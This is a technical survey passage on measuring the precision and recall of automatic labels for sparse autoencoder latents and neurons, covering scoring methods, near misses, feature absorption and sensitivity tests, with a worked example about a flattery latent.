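Measuring a label's precision on natural text is laborious because it requires finding texts that fit the label. If one text in a hundred contains flattery, a language model would have to read about 5,000 texts to find 50 that do, and would have to start again for every new label. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) considered this too computationally intensive for English labels. They used word patterns instead, which a program can match against any amount of text with very little computation.

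Their method starts from up to 16 random passages on which a latent fires. For each one, a program does the following:

1. It looks for the shortest stretch of tokens, ending where the latent fires, that still produces at least half of the original activation.
2. It replaces each token in the stretch with a blank. If the latent still fires, that position becomes a wildcard.
3. It adds a blank at the beginning, to find out whether the position in the text matters.

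The resulting collection of patterns is the label. Its recall is measured on another 16 passages on which the latent fires, and its precision on texts that match the patterns.

Gao and colleagues show two latents whose labels scored very differently. The first fires in passages with pranks and puns, and its label had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56. Nearly everything that matched the label's patterns made the latent fire, but the patterns missed almost half of its activity, as one might expect of a list compiled from 16 passages. The second latent fires on some of the digits in dates, times and serial numbers. Its label was almost useless, with a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05.

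The second latent may still follow a rule that word patterns cannot express. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the method captures only very simple patterns, so a latent that consistently responds to a subject in any wording would score badly. Word patterns are therefore a better test of latents for particular words than of latents for flattery or deception.

The design of the SAE also affected precision and recall. On GPT-2 Small, Gao and colleagues compared SAEs that keep only the largest activations with an older design that keeps every positive one. Labels for the newer SAEs had more than 1.5 times the recall and only slightly lower precision. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that the newer SAEs have fewer spurious weak activations, which no label could have covered.

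### Measurements on SAE labels

In more recent work on SAE labels, measured precision is high or low depending on the test. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) uses the automatic scoring of Paulo and colleagues and reports an average precision of 0.85, a recall of 0.64 and an F1 of 0.70. The paper attributes the lower recall to the explainer model having mainly seen passages where the latent fired most strongly, while the test also included weaker ones. These labels look more accurate than those for GPT-2 XL, but mostly too narrow. However, precision was measured on a test set in which the latent fires far more often than in ordinary text.

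Precision looks much worse when researchers start from the label and write texts to fit it, a test that comes close to measuring label precision. Han and colleagues ran such a test to compare *SAGE* with Neuronpedia's method. Neuronpedia's labels did fairly well at one layer of Gemma 2 2B but very badly at one layer of GPT-OSS-20B. Tian and colleagues noticed something similar while designing their sensitivity test. When they added automatic labels to the language model's prompt, the texts it wrote made the latent fire less often than when the prompt had only the passages. After reading samples, they concluded that the labels were sometimes too general and imprecise.

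*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports two measures similar to label precision and recall, for 1,000 random latents or neurons at a time. "Clarity" is similar to precision. A language model writes texts from the label, and clarity is high if the latent's activations separate these texts from random ones. "Purity" is similar to recall. A language model rates whether natural texts express the label, and purity is low if the latent fires strongly on texts that don't. Both measures run from 0 to 1, and the figures below are for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B.

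| What the labels describe | Source of the labels | Clarity | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Puri and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Latents, SAE with 16,000 | Puri and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Latents, SAE with 16,000 | Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Latents, SAE with 65,000 | Puri and colleagues | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Latents, SAE with 65,000 | Neuronpedia | 0.29 | 0.56 |

The first two rows use the same labelling method, so they allow a direct comparison of neurons and latents. Latents have higher purity but lower clarity. A latent responds to fewer unrelated things than a neuron, so a short label covers more of what it does, but the latent is also more specific, so the label tends to be too broad. Puri and colleagues found a cluster of latents with low clarity and reasonably high purity, including one that fires on the expression "under someone's belt" but is labelled "belt". The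 problem is worse in larger SAEs, perhaps because they divide concepts more finely than the explainer model can describe.

Better labelling closes part of the gap. On the smaller SAE, Puri and colleagues used a revised prompt and cleaner text to raise clarity from Neuronpedia's 0.43 to 0.57. Showing the explainer model 50 passages instead of five raised it only from 0.56 to 0.60, which fits the earlier finding that more passages of the same kind help little.

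Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, 2025) also conclude that SAE labels tend to be too broad. They test labels on sentences that do not activate the latent but closely resemble sentences that do, because these are the most likely to show that a label is too broad.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes such near misses in its tests. The explainer model receives up to ten of the passages that activate the latent most strongly and five from each quarter of the activation range. The test then uses up to 50 passages on which the latent fires, 50 random ones on which it doesn't, and up to 50 on which it doesn't fire but a latent with a similar decoder direction does. In the invented example, the latent for flattery of poems might well have neighbours for other kinds of flattery. Passages that activate those neighbours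 would fit the label "flattery" without making the latent fire, so they would lower the label's score. The paper reports this score as AUROC, the probability that the scorer model rates a passage on which the latent fires above one on which it doesn't. AUROC is useful for comparing labels, but it can't be converted into the share of flattering texts that a clamp on the latent would affect.

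## Why automatic scores pass labels that are too broad

Automatic scores measure how well a scorer model can use a label to predict where the latent fires. They catch most wrong labels and many that are too narrow, but they often miss labels that are too broad. Only texts that fit the label but don't make the latent fire can show that a label is too broad, and the usual tests contain very few of them.

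### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Bills and colleagues introduced simulation in 2023, along with their labels for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. It has three steps:

1. Collect some passages on which the unit fires most strongly and some random ones.
2. Give the scorer model the label and the passages, and have it predict how strongly the unit fires on each token.
3. Compute the correlation between the predictions, s, and the true activations, a, over all tokens t:

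score = Σ (s_t − s̄)(a_t − ā) / √( Σ (s_t − s̄)² × Σ (a_t − ā)² )

The bars denote averages. The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and about 0 if the two are unrelated. The passages that activate the latent most strongly are included because simulating hundreds of passages per latent would be expensive, and a small random sample would hardly ever include one on which the latent fires. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that this choice biases the score.

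Paulo and colleagues proposed detection and fuzzing as tests that need less compute. In detection, the scorer model reads the label and a passage, and answers whether the latent fires anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, some tokens are marked, and the scorer model answers whether the marks are on the tokens where the latent fires. Both scores are the share of correct answers. For their main comparisons, they tested each label on 100 passages where the latent fires, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 where it does not, so guessing would give 50%.

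Detection doesn't test where in a passage the latent fires, so a label can score well if it describes the right kind of passage but the wrong word. A label can score well in fuzzing if it names the right word but omits the context it must appear in. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using both methods.

By their estimate, scoring 100,000 latents with Llama 70B costs $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing and at least $3,600 for simulation. Even detection costs about 30 times as much per latent as writing the label does, so researchers have a reason to keep their tests small. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which presents a language model built so that few neurons are active at once, uses ten firing and ten silent passages for each neuron. The benchmark SAEBench scores SAEs in a similar way. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives its formula as

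score = (1/M) Σ 1[ŷ_m = y_m]

where M is the number of passages, y_m records whether the latent fires on passage m, and ŷ_m is the scorer model's prediction. This is accuracy, although the paper calls it "average precision". Readers who take the name literally may think that the score measures the very thing it is worst at measuring.

*Sparse Transformer* defends the test by saying that it agrees closely with human judgement. Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 labels on 700 passages and did find fair agreement, with correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. But the raters considered one passage at a time and chose among four options, from "Explanation not related to the text" to "Explanation describes the activation of the tokens". On any passage where the latent fires, a label that is too broad deserves the top rating. The scale has an option for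 incomplete labels but none for overly broad ones, so these correlations are poor evidence that the scores can detect broad labels.

### The shortage of near misses

Gao and colleagues cite a case, found by Bills and colleagues, of a unit that fires at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" is far too broad, since the unit doesn't fire on "bus stop" or "stop the car", yet the label gets a high simulation score. In the passages that activate the unit most strongly, "stop" follows "don't" or "can't", so a scorer model that predicts activity on every "stop" is right about them. The random passages used in scoring seldom contain the word. Gao and colleagues conclude that simulation depends disproportionately on recall, and they add that the problem is worse in larger SAEs, whose latents are more specific.

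Huang and colleagues calculated how likely such a test is to catch the mistake. Their example is a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has a label covering both 2000 and 2001, which gives it a precision of 0.5. The simulation test they examined used five of the strongest passages and five random ones. The strongest passages all contain "2000", so only a random passage with "2001" in it can reveal the error. If n is the share of texts in the corpus that contain "2001", a random passage lacks it with probability 1 − n, and all five lack it with probability (1 − n)^5. The probability that at least one contains it is therefore

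1 − (1 − n)^5 ≈ 5n

where the approximation holds for small n. In a large corpus n is usually tiny, and the label will probably get a perfect score although half of what it covers is wrong.

The invented example of the latent for flattery of poems shows how many random texts a test would need. Of the 100,000 texts in that corpus, 950 contain other kinds of flattery. These are near misses for the label "flattery", so n is 0.95%. A sample of five random texts has a 4.7% chance of including at least one near miss, and a sample of 50 has a 38% chance. A 95% chance would require 314 texts, or about 30,000 if the near miss occurred in only one text in 10,000.

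Detection has the same problem. Suppose that a test uses 50 texts on which the latent fires and 50 random ones on which it doesn't, and that the scorer model applies every label perfectly. On average, the three labels from the example would do as follows:

| Label | Correct on 50 firing texts | Correct on 50 silent texts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too broad | 50 | 49.5 | 99.5% |
| Too narrow | 2.5 | 50 | 52.5% |
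| Wrong | 0.5 | 49.5 | 50% |

The narrow and wrong labels score barely better than guessing, so anyone who looks at the scores will discard those labels. The broad label has a precision of 5% but scores only half a percentage point less than a perfect label would. In 62% of such tests, every answer based on the broad label would be correct.

The reason is visible in the formula for accuracy on a test set that is half firing and half silent:

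accuracy = ½ (label recall + 1 − f)

The share of texts that fit the label among those that don't activate the latent is f. Recall counts fully toward the score, but low precision lowers it only through f, which is small when the label's subject is rare. The test can catch a broad label if its subject is common. For example, the explainer model labeled a latent about food as being about prepositions, articles and words for possession. That label scored 54% because nearly every English passage contains such words. Flattery and deception are too rare for the test to catch overly broad labels about them in this way.

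A precision figure from a test set of this kind can also mislead. In the example, the scorer model would on average mark 50.5 of the 100 texts as ones where the latent fires, and about 50 of those would be correct, a precision of 99% where the true figure is 5%. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* takes a median detection accuracy of 75% as a sign that most of its labels are faithful. If the latents were silent on half of the test passages, its average precision of 0.85 and recall of 0.64 imply that the scorer model wrongly marked about 11% of the silent passages. At those rates, if a latent fires on 100 of 100,000 ordinary passages, the scorer model would mark 64 passages correctly and about 11,000 wrongly, a precision below 1%. This calculation is rough because averages over many latents don't combine exactly and some of the false positives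 are probably slips by the scorer model, but 0.85 is clearly not an estimate of how often these latents fire on texts that fit their labels.

### Tests that use only the strongest activations

A narrow label can also pass if the firing half of the test comes from the top of the activation range. Suppose a latent for flattery of every kind fires most strongly when somebody flatters a poem. The label "flattery of somebody's poems" scores 52.5% when the firing texts are chosen at random, but 100% when they are the 50 strongest. Paulo and colleagues had to test across the whole range to discover that labels written from the strongest passages miss weaker activity. They criticise the common practice of writing a label from the strongest passages and then testing it on a small part of the range. *Sparse Transformer* partly follows this practice. It writes labels from the strongest passages, and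 although it also tests them on passages from elsewhere in the range, stronger passages are more likely to be selected.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) measured the effect by recomputing simulation scores with random passages only. The scores fell significantly, though SAE latents still did better than the baselines. According to the paper, random passages are the true test of a label if the sample is large enough. Random passages remove the bias towards strong activations, but a small sample contains few near misses and few texts on which the latent fires.

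### Human labels with low scores

If the scores cannot recognise a broad label, they may also undervalue a careful one. Parkhamchuk and Payne had interpretability researchers label latents by hand, using Neuronpedia to try out prompts and to steer the model. They compared these labels with those of their agent and of the standard pipeline on 27 latents:

| Who wrote the labels | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding |
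|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% |
| Standard pipeline | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% |

The embedding test, also from Paulo and colleagues, uses a small embedding network instead of a scorer model's judgement. The network turns the label and each passage into vectors, and the test measures whether passages that activate the latent are closer to the label than other passages are.

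Parkhamchuk and Payne's human labels had the highest average score on only one of the 27 latents. They think the scorer model penalises careful labels. Their labels mention edge cases, boundaries and effects on the output, and these qualifications may lead to errors when the model has to give a yes or no answer. Another possible explanation is that the human labels are worse at predicting the latents' activity.

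One latent supports the first explanation. The pipeline's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% in detection, while the human label, which adds "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. Every passage that fits the pipeline's label also fits the human one, so a scorer model that applied both correctly would find at least as many of the passages where the latent fires with the human label. The additions could lower the score only on passages where the latent doesn't fire but "thus far" or "to date" appears, and random passages rarely contain either phrase. Most of the gap must therefore come from the scorer model misapplying the human label. If the human label is right, it is more useful to someone who wants to clamp this latent, because it shows that the clamp also affects "to date".

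Another latent is harder to explain this way. Its human label, about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, scored 30.5% in detection and 26.5% in fuzzing. A scorer model that was only guessing should get about 50%. Scores this low mean that either the label is misleading or the scorer model consistently misreads it. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that the label was accurate when they tested it manually, which would mean the scorer model was misreading it.

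The embedding scores are almost equal, as one would expect if the human labels describe the right subject and only their qualifications cause trouble. This is weak support because embedding scores had a correlation of just 0.32 with the human ratings that Paulo and colleagues collected. The comparison also favours the automatic labels, because Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote and scored them, and it may apply labels in its own style more accurately. With 27 latents from one layer, the result can't settle whether the human labels are better or worse, but it is a reason not to rank labels by detection score alone.

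Optimising for such a score will probably produce labels that suit the scorer model. Parkhamchuk and Payne wrote a simple script that tried several labelling strategies on each latent and kept the label with the highest score. The script outperformed both the pipeline and the agent, and they concluded that everything they had tried tended towards gaming the scores.

### Near misses from similar latents

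The obvious remedy is to include near misses in the test deliberately. If the 50 texts that don't activate the feature in the flattery example all contained other kinds of flattery, the label "flattery" would be wrong about all of them, and its accuracy would fall from 99.5% to 50%. Such texts are hard to find automatically, though, and Paulo and colleagues write that the choice of non-activating passages needs refinement.

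*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* also tests labels on harder silent passages, where the labeled latent doesn't fire but one with a similar decoder direction does. For 100 random latents in each of eight models, it reports AUROC separately for these passages and for random silent ones, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. Qwen2.5 32B wrote the labels and Mistral Small scored them. The models' averages ranged from 0.72 to 0.83 on random passages and from 0.64 to 0.71 on the harder ones. The mean across the eight models fell from 0.79 to 0.68, reducing the margin over guessing by more than a third.

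The harder passages can also change which labels look better. When the two models swapped roles, the means were 0.76 on random passages and 0.68 on harder ones. With random passages, Qwen appears to write better labels than Mistral, but with harder ones, the difference disappears. (The scorer model changed too, so this is not a clean comparison of the two writers.)

Broad labels may explain only part of the drop. A scorer model can make mistakes on close cases even when the label is right, and a similar decoder direction does not guarantee that a passage fits the label. The method also depends on the SAE. If the SAE has no latent for flattery of cooking or clothes, the test may leave out those kinds of flattery.

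Ma and colleagues avoid this dependence on neighbouring latents by using similarity between sentences to look for near misses. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) go further and use a language model to guide the search for counterexamples. They suspect that latents which seem to represent reasoning may respond to cues that usually accompany it, so they also test whether inserting tokens into texts is enough to make a latent fire. For example, a label that mentions reasoning would be too broad for a latent that fires on the word "therefore", but ordinary passages might never reveal this because the word and the reasoning so often occur together.

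### Texts written from the label

Having a language model write test texts from the label also produces near misses. Huang and colleagues point out that this removes the sampling problem in their example. If the label is "2000 and 2001", about half of the test texts contain "2001", no matter how rare it is in the corpus, so the label's precision of one half becomes obvious.

*FADE*, the framework of Puri and colleagues, combines such a test, clarity, with three others:

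- **Clarity** is |2P − 1|, where P is the probability that the latent's activation is higher on a text written from the label than on a random natural one.
- **Responsiveness** uses the same formula on natural texts alone. A language model rates whether each text expresses the label clearly, partly or not at all, and the partial cases drop out.
- **Purity** uses the same rated texts, ranked by activation. It is the average precision, Σ (r_j − r_{j−1}) p_j, where p_j is the share of texts above the jth threshold that express the label, and r_j is the share of all texts expressing the label that lie above it.
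- **Faithfulness** concerns the model's output. Puri and colleagues amplify the latent at several strengths and record the share of continuations that express the label. If R is the highest share and R₀ is the share with the latent at zero, faithfulness is (R − R₀) / (1 − R₀), or 0 if that is negative.

Clarity is the measure that detects labels that are too broad. If the latent that fires only on flattery of poems were labeled "flattery", its clarity would be about 0.05, assuming the written texts were as varied as those in the corpus and ties counted as half. Its responsiveness and purity could still be high, as they were for the latent labeled "belt".

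Neuronpedia's labels show the same pattern. Their clarity was much lower on the larger of the two Gemma Scope SAEs, but their responsiveness hardly differed, at 0.67 on the smaller and 0.64 on the larger. Anyone who tested these labels only on natural texts would have concluded that they were about equally good on both SAEs.

Puri and colleagues also checked whether a high simulation score predicts good results on their own measures. They took labels that an earlier project had published for neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and selected the top 10% by simulation score. These had only slightly higher clarity and responsiveness than the rest of the sample, and lower purity, meaning the neurons fired strongly on texts that the labels left out. This is probably consistent with the claim that simulation depends on recall, because a few of the strongest passages show only part of what a neuron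 responds to, so a label can have perfect recall on them and still be too narrow. Puri and colleagues say purity was low because the earlier project had trained its explainer model on labels that did well in simulation.

Faithfulness was low throughout, at 0.13 to 0.17 for latents in these two SAEs and about 0.01 for neurons in the same model, Gemma 2 2B. A low value could mean that the label is wrong about the output, that the latent has little influence on the output, or that none of the strengths tested suited the latent, so faithfulness is weak evidence about whether a label is too broad.

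Puri and colleagues note that earlier tests with written texts used only five to 20 of them, often with a rigid structure or built around particular words. Such texts may also keep to typical examples of a subject, which can make a broad label look better than it is. *FADE* depends on a language model's judgement too. GPT-4o mini, which did the rating, agreed with the stronger GPT-4o on 93% of the texts that GPT-4o rated as not expressing the label, but on only 79% of those it rated as clearly expressing it.

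### High scores without a trained model

Even an accurate label with a good score may belong to a latent that reflects nothing the language model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights, which have learned nothing from text. In many settings, across a wide range of Pythia model sizes, the labels for these latents scored about as well as labels for latents from trained models.

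Labels for a random transformer's latents may still be correct. The transformer's activations depend on which token it is reading, so an SAE can probably find latents that fire on particular words, and a label such as "the word 'stop'" may fit one of them exactly. But a high average score on a trained model could also come from such simple latents. Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely compare their scores with those from a randomised model and measure how abstract the latents are.

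Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used trained language models and randomised parts of the SAEs instead. In some SAEs they froze the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values, and in others they let the decoder directions move only slightly. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, though each score comes from a single training run. Paulo and colleagues had found a much larger gap, but their random SAE was not trained at all, whereas here the unfrozen parts could adapt to the random ones.

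The scores can still detect some differences. In *Sparse Transformer*, neurons of the sparse model scored 0.87, and those of an ordinary model that predicts text equally well scored 0.61. The experiment with frozen decoders is more worrying for somebody choosing a clamp, because a clamp adds a multiple of the decoder direction, while simulation, detection and fuzzing depend only on where the latent fires.

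## Latents that no short label fits

Rewording a label can't fix a fault in the latent itself. Suppose a latent labelled "flattery" fires on 700 of the 1,000 flattering texts in a corpus and on nothing else, which gives the label a precision of 70%. If the other 300 texts are the ones that flatter somebody's cooking, changing the label to "flattery, except of cooking" would make it exact. If those 300 texts have nothing in common that a person could name, the precision is still 70%, but the only accurate label is a long list of exceptions.

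A test that relies on the label can't distinguish these cases. Tian and colleagues point out that this is a bigger problem for latents than for neurons. A neuron is part of the language model, so a label that fails to predict it is a poor label, but a latent comes from a separate training process, which can also go wrong.

### One concept in several latents

A small SAE may have one latent for mathematics where a larger SAE has separate latents for algebra and geometry. Researchers call this splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied it with a task in which a language model gives the first letter of a word. The task is convenient because it is clear which words begin with L.

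In one Gemma Scope SAE, latent 7112 appears to fire on tokens that begin with a lower-case "l" and latent 7657 on tokens that begin with a capital "L". To find such cases automatically, Chanin and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise a letter from one latent's activation, then from two, and so on up to 15. They counted a letter as split if adding a latent raised the classifier's F1 by more than 0.03. A second latent improved the classifier considerably for L but barely for N. Splitting was more common in SAEs that let fewer latents fire at once.

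Both L latents can have short, accurate labels, and Chanin and colleagues don't think this kind of splitting is necessarily a problem. It mainly causes trouble for someone who starts from the concept, because no single latent covers all of "begins with L". A person who clamps only the first search result will affect only part of the concept, even though that latent's label is accurate.

### Latents with arbitrary gaps

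Absorption is a more serious fault. Latent 6510 in a layer 3 Gemma Scope SAE seems to detect tokens that begin with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on "short". The model can still give the first letter of "short", so it must get that information from something other than this latent.

On that token, latent 1085 fires instead, as it does on "SHORT" and other forms of the word. Chanin and colleagues checked whether this latent also carries information about the first letter. They had trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on labelled examples to recognise words beginning with S from the activation vector. The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. That is about a fifth of the similarity for latent 6510, but latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short",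 so it adds a similar amount of "begins with S" to the activation vector.

Latent 1085, the latent for "short", had absorbed the more general concept. Setting it to zero on "short" reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than zeroing any other latent. The effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues had already removed the part of the latent's direction that lies along the probe's.

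Training rewards this arrangement. An SAE can represent the two concepts in either of these ways:

| | General latent fires on | Specific latent fires on | Specific latent's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without absorption | All words beginning with S | "short" | "short" |
| With absorption | Words beginning with S, except "short" | "short" | "short" plus "begins with S" |

The two reconstruct the activation vector equally well, but on the word "short" the first uses two latents and the second uses one. Training favours reconstructions that use fewer latents, so it favours absorption.

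Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a toy model with four concepts and four latents. One concept was present in 25% of the activation vectors and the others in 5% each. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one of the rarer concepts was changed to occur only with the common one, its latent absorbed the common concept. With separate latents for these two concepts, an average of 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 latents would fire per vector. With absorption, the average is 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25, which is a sixth lower, with no loss of accuracy.

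A label such as "words beginning with S" is then too broad for latent 6510, but a careful explainer model would write it anyway, because every passage it sees fits. Even an agent that tests its labels would notice the gap only if it happened to try "short". (Clamping latent 6510 to zero does nothing on "short", where the latent is already silent.)

Chanin and colleagues measured how common absorption is by looking for words whose first letter the probe identified correctly but on which none of the main latents for that letter fired. They counted a word as a case of absorption if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the model's answer and that latent's direction had a similarity of more than 0.025 with the probe's. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in SAEs with more latents or with fewer firing at once. The count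 is probably too low because it leaves out words on which several latents share the absorbed concept or the main latent still fires weakly. The method also does not work beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the information about the letter to another token.

Allowing more latents to fire doesn't solve the problem. The main latent for a letter missed many words beginning with that letter when few latents fired at once, and responded to more words beginning with other letters when many fired. As a prediction of when the latent fires, the label "words beginning with S" therefore has low precision in the sparsest SAEs and low recall in the least sparse. None of the SAEs matched the probe.

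Chanin and colleagues warn that the same gaps could affect latents for bias or deception, although they tested only spelling. The rates they measured may not hold for other subjects, because spelling may be an extreme case: every word implies its first letter, so thousands of specific concepts could each absorb a general one. But flattery of a poem also implies flattery in general, and training an SAE with a latent for each creates the same pressure to keep the general latent silent when the specific one fires.

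### Latents with several meanings

Some latents seem to have several meanings only because they are poorly labeled. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that fires on buffers, "buff" and "Buffy". These have no common subject, but the label "words containing 'buff'" would probably cover them. The problem is in the latent itself only if no short description covers the texts it fires on.

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) introduces a method that gives each unit five labels instead of one. It takes 1,000 texts from the top 1% by average activation, and a small language model turns each text into a vector that represents its meaning. A clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into five groups, and Gemini 1.5 Pro labels each group from the 20 texts that activate the unit most strongly. The unit probably has one meaning if the five labels are similar and several if they differ widely.

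The main example is neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI had listed as "possibly monosemantic" (having only one meaning). The method gave it labels about quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles. For another neuron, Gemini and a human annotator both found groups of texts about special occasions and about US presidents. It is hard to think of a short label that covers both without covering much else.

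Both examples are neurons. Of the four sets of units the paper compares, the Gemma Scope SAE latents had the most similar labels at every layer tested, which suggests that unrelated meanings are a smaller problem for SAE latents than for neurons.

Writing more labels may not help much with latents either. The paper tests labels by having Gemini write ten texts from each one and measuring how well the unit's activation separates them from 1,000 control texts, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing:

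| Labels | GPT-2 XL neurons | Gemma Scope latents |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the five | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Average of the five | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Single label from an earlier method | 0.64 | 0.58 |

The earlier method differs between the two columns, and each figure comes from 60 units. Taking the best of five labels has an unfair advantage over using a single label, because it allows five attempts. When the researchers gave GPT-2 XL neurons labels that belonged to other neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65. The real labels scored clearly higher, so the method does find something in neurons. For Gemma Scope latents, the best of five shows no advantage over a single label. The test may also be too strict for latents, because the paper's formula counts a tie as a failure, and a latent that is inactive on both texts produces a tie.

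### Sensitivity without labels

Tian and colleagues' sensitivity test does not use labels. For each latent, it takes 15 example passages from 2 million tokens of text. Ten are those on which the latent activates most strongly, and the other five are sampled with a preference for high activations. GPT-4.1-mini receives these examples with the relevant tokens marked and has to write new passages that share what the examples have in common and vary in the same ways.

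A latent's sensitivity is the share of new passages that make it fire. Tian and colleagues describe it as the score a perfect label would get, one neither broader nor narrower than the examples. If a latent's sensitivity is 0.2, rewording its label is unlikely to raise the label's precision much above 0.2 on texts of this kind.

They applied the method to a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Only 82 (6%) of the 1,347 latents with an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (1.7%) had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. The other 94% fired on more than half of the new passages, so a reader could easily be misled by the abstract's statement that "many interpretable features have poor sensitivity" into thinking that most do.

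The low figures could mean that GPT-4.1-mini wrote unsuitable passages, so Tian and colleagues had people compare passages with real examples without knowing where each came from. The raters judged 79% of the 62 passages that had failed to activate a latent to be "indistinguishable" from the examples, and only one to be "unrelated". They also judged 83% of the 24 passages that did activate the latent to be indistinguishable. They rated all 16 passages written for a different latent as unrelated or only weakly related. The failures therefore seem to come mostly from the latents. A latent might still follow a consistent rule that the raters couldn't see, but a label in plain English would miss that rule too.

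Some failures have a simpler cause, which is that too little text comes before the token that should make the latent fire. In about 30% of the new passages, five or fewer tokens came before it, and failures were more common when this lead-in was short. Eight of the high-scoring latents had a sensitivity of zero, and Tian and colleagues suspect that short lead-ins may explain three of the eight.

The 6% also applies only to the SAE latents that Tian and colleagues kept, which were 2,061 of an initial 10,000. They dropped any latent with fewer than 15 passages in the sample, and any that stopped firing on more than a tenth of its passages when those were shortened. They acknowledge that this favours common latents and simple ones that need little context. A latent for flattery or deception that depends on an earlier part of the conversation would probably not have passed these filters.

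Average sensitivity fell as SAEs grew wider, from between 0.92 and 0.94 for Gemma Scope SAEs with 65,000 latents to between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. The decline appeared in all seven SAE designs that Tian and colleagues examined and remained after they adjusted for how often latents fire. Sensitivity was also lower in SAEs that let fewer latents fire at once. Absorption would produce both patterns, though the study doesn't establish why any particular latent fails.

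### Artificial data with known concepts

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a real language model, so researchers can't check directly how well latents match them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, train SAEs on artificial activation vectors instead. They define 16,384 concepts, each with its own direction d_i in a space of 768 dimensions, and compute each vector as

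a = Σ c_i d_i + b

where b is a constant and c_i is the strength of concept i, which is zero for all but about 34 concepts at a time. Some concepts are much more common than others. About two thirds belong to hierarchies like that of animal, dog and golden retriever, in which the specific concept never occurs without the general one.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso match each latent to the concept with the most similar direction, then measure how well the latent's firing predicts whether that concept is present. They use no labels, but the matching in effect gives every latent the best label it could have. The best SAE design reached an average F1 of about 0.88. At that score, a latent with equal precision and recall would miss about one in eight occurrences of its concept, and about one in eight of its firings would be on something else. As in the spelling task, letting more latents fire reduced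 missed occurrences but increased false firings.

Linear probes reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the same kind of data, so the information was recoverable. The comparison somewhat favors the probes, because they learned from labeled examples, while the SAEs had no labels, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested the probes on only the 4,096 most common concepts. The SAEs also had 4,096 latents for four times as many concepts, which encourages an SAE to mix several concepts in one latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this ratio, reasoning that real SAEs also have fewer latents than the model has concepts.

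The figure of 0.88 can't be carried over to a real model, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to guess how many concepts there are, how much their directions overlap and how they form hierarchies. But they built the data so that every concept is a direction, which is the assumption behind SAEs, and the latents were still imperfect. Latents can therefore be faulty even when that assumption holds.

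Korznikov and colleagues got much worse results from a similar test with 3,200 concepts in only 100 dimensions, where directions overlap more. Their SAEs had as many latents as concepts. When some concepts were much rarer than others, three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the concepts and the fourth recovered 43%, although all four reconstructed about 71% of the variance. Nearly all the recovered concepts were among the most common. In a real SAE, a rare concept may likewise have no latent of its own, but a search of the labels will still return the closest matches.

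## Labels that describe what triggers a latent, not what it does

A label can predict exactly when a latent fires but poorly predict what clamping it does. The label comes from texts on which the latent fires, whereas clamping adds the latent's decoder direction, which later layers turn into a change in the output. Training fits the encoder and decoder together, so a latent's triggers and effects are related. But a token's activation vector holds both information about the text so far and preparation for the next token, and a label may describe only one of these.

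### Swapping a neuron's value between prompts

Huang and colleagues tested the effects of neurons in 2023, alongside their measurements of label precision and recall. They illustrate the test with a neuron whose label is about years:

1. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's value.
2. Run it on "The year after 2023 is", but set the neuron to the recorded value.
3. Check whether the model now answers 2001 instead of 2024.

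If the model still answers 2024, the neuron may well fire on years, but the model doesn't rely on it for the answer. The score is the share of prompt pairs for which the answer changes as the label predicts.

The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, putting a verb into the past tense and naming a country's capital. Because single neurons have little influence, Huang and colleagues swapped the values of many at once, from 1% to 100% of the neurons in one or more layers. They chose the neurons at random, by how confidently GPT-4 had given them a label that fits the task, or by how closely their activations tracked the concept in the test prompts.

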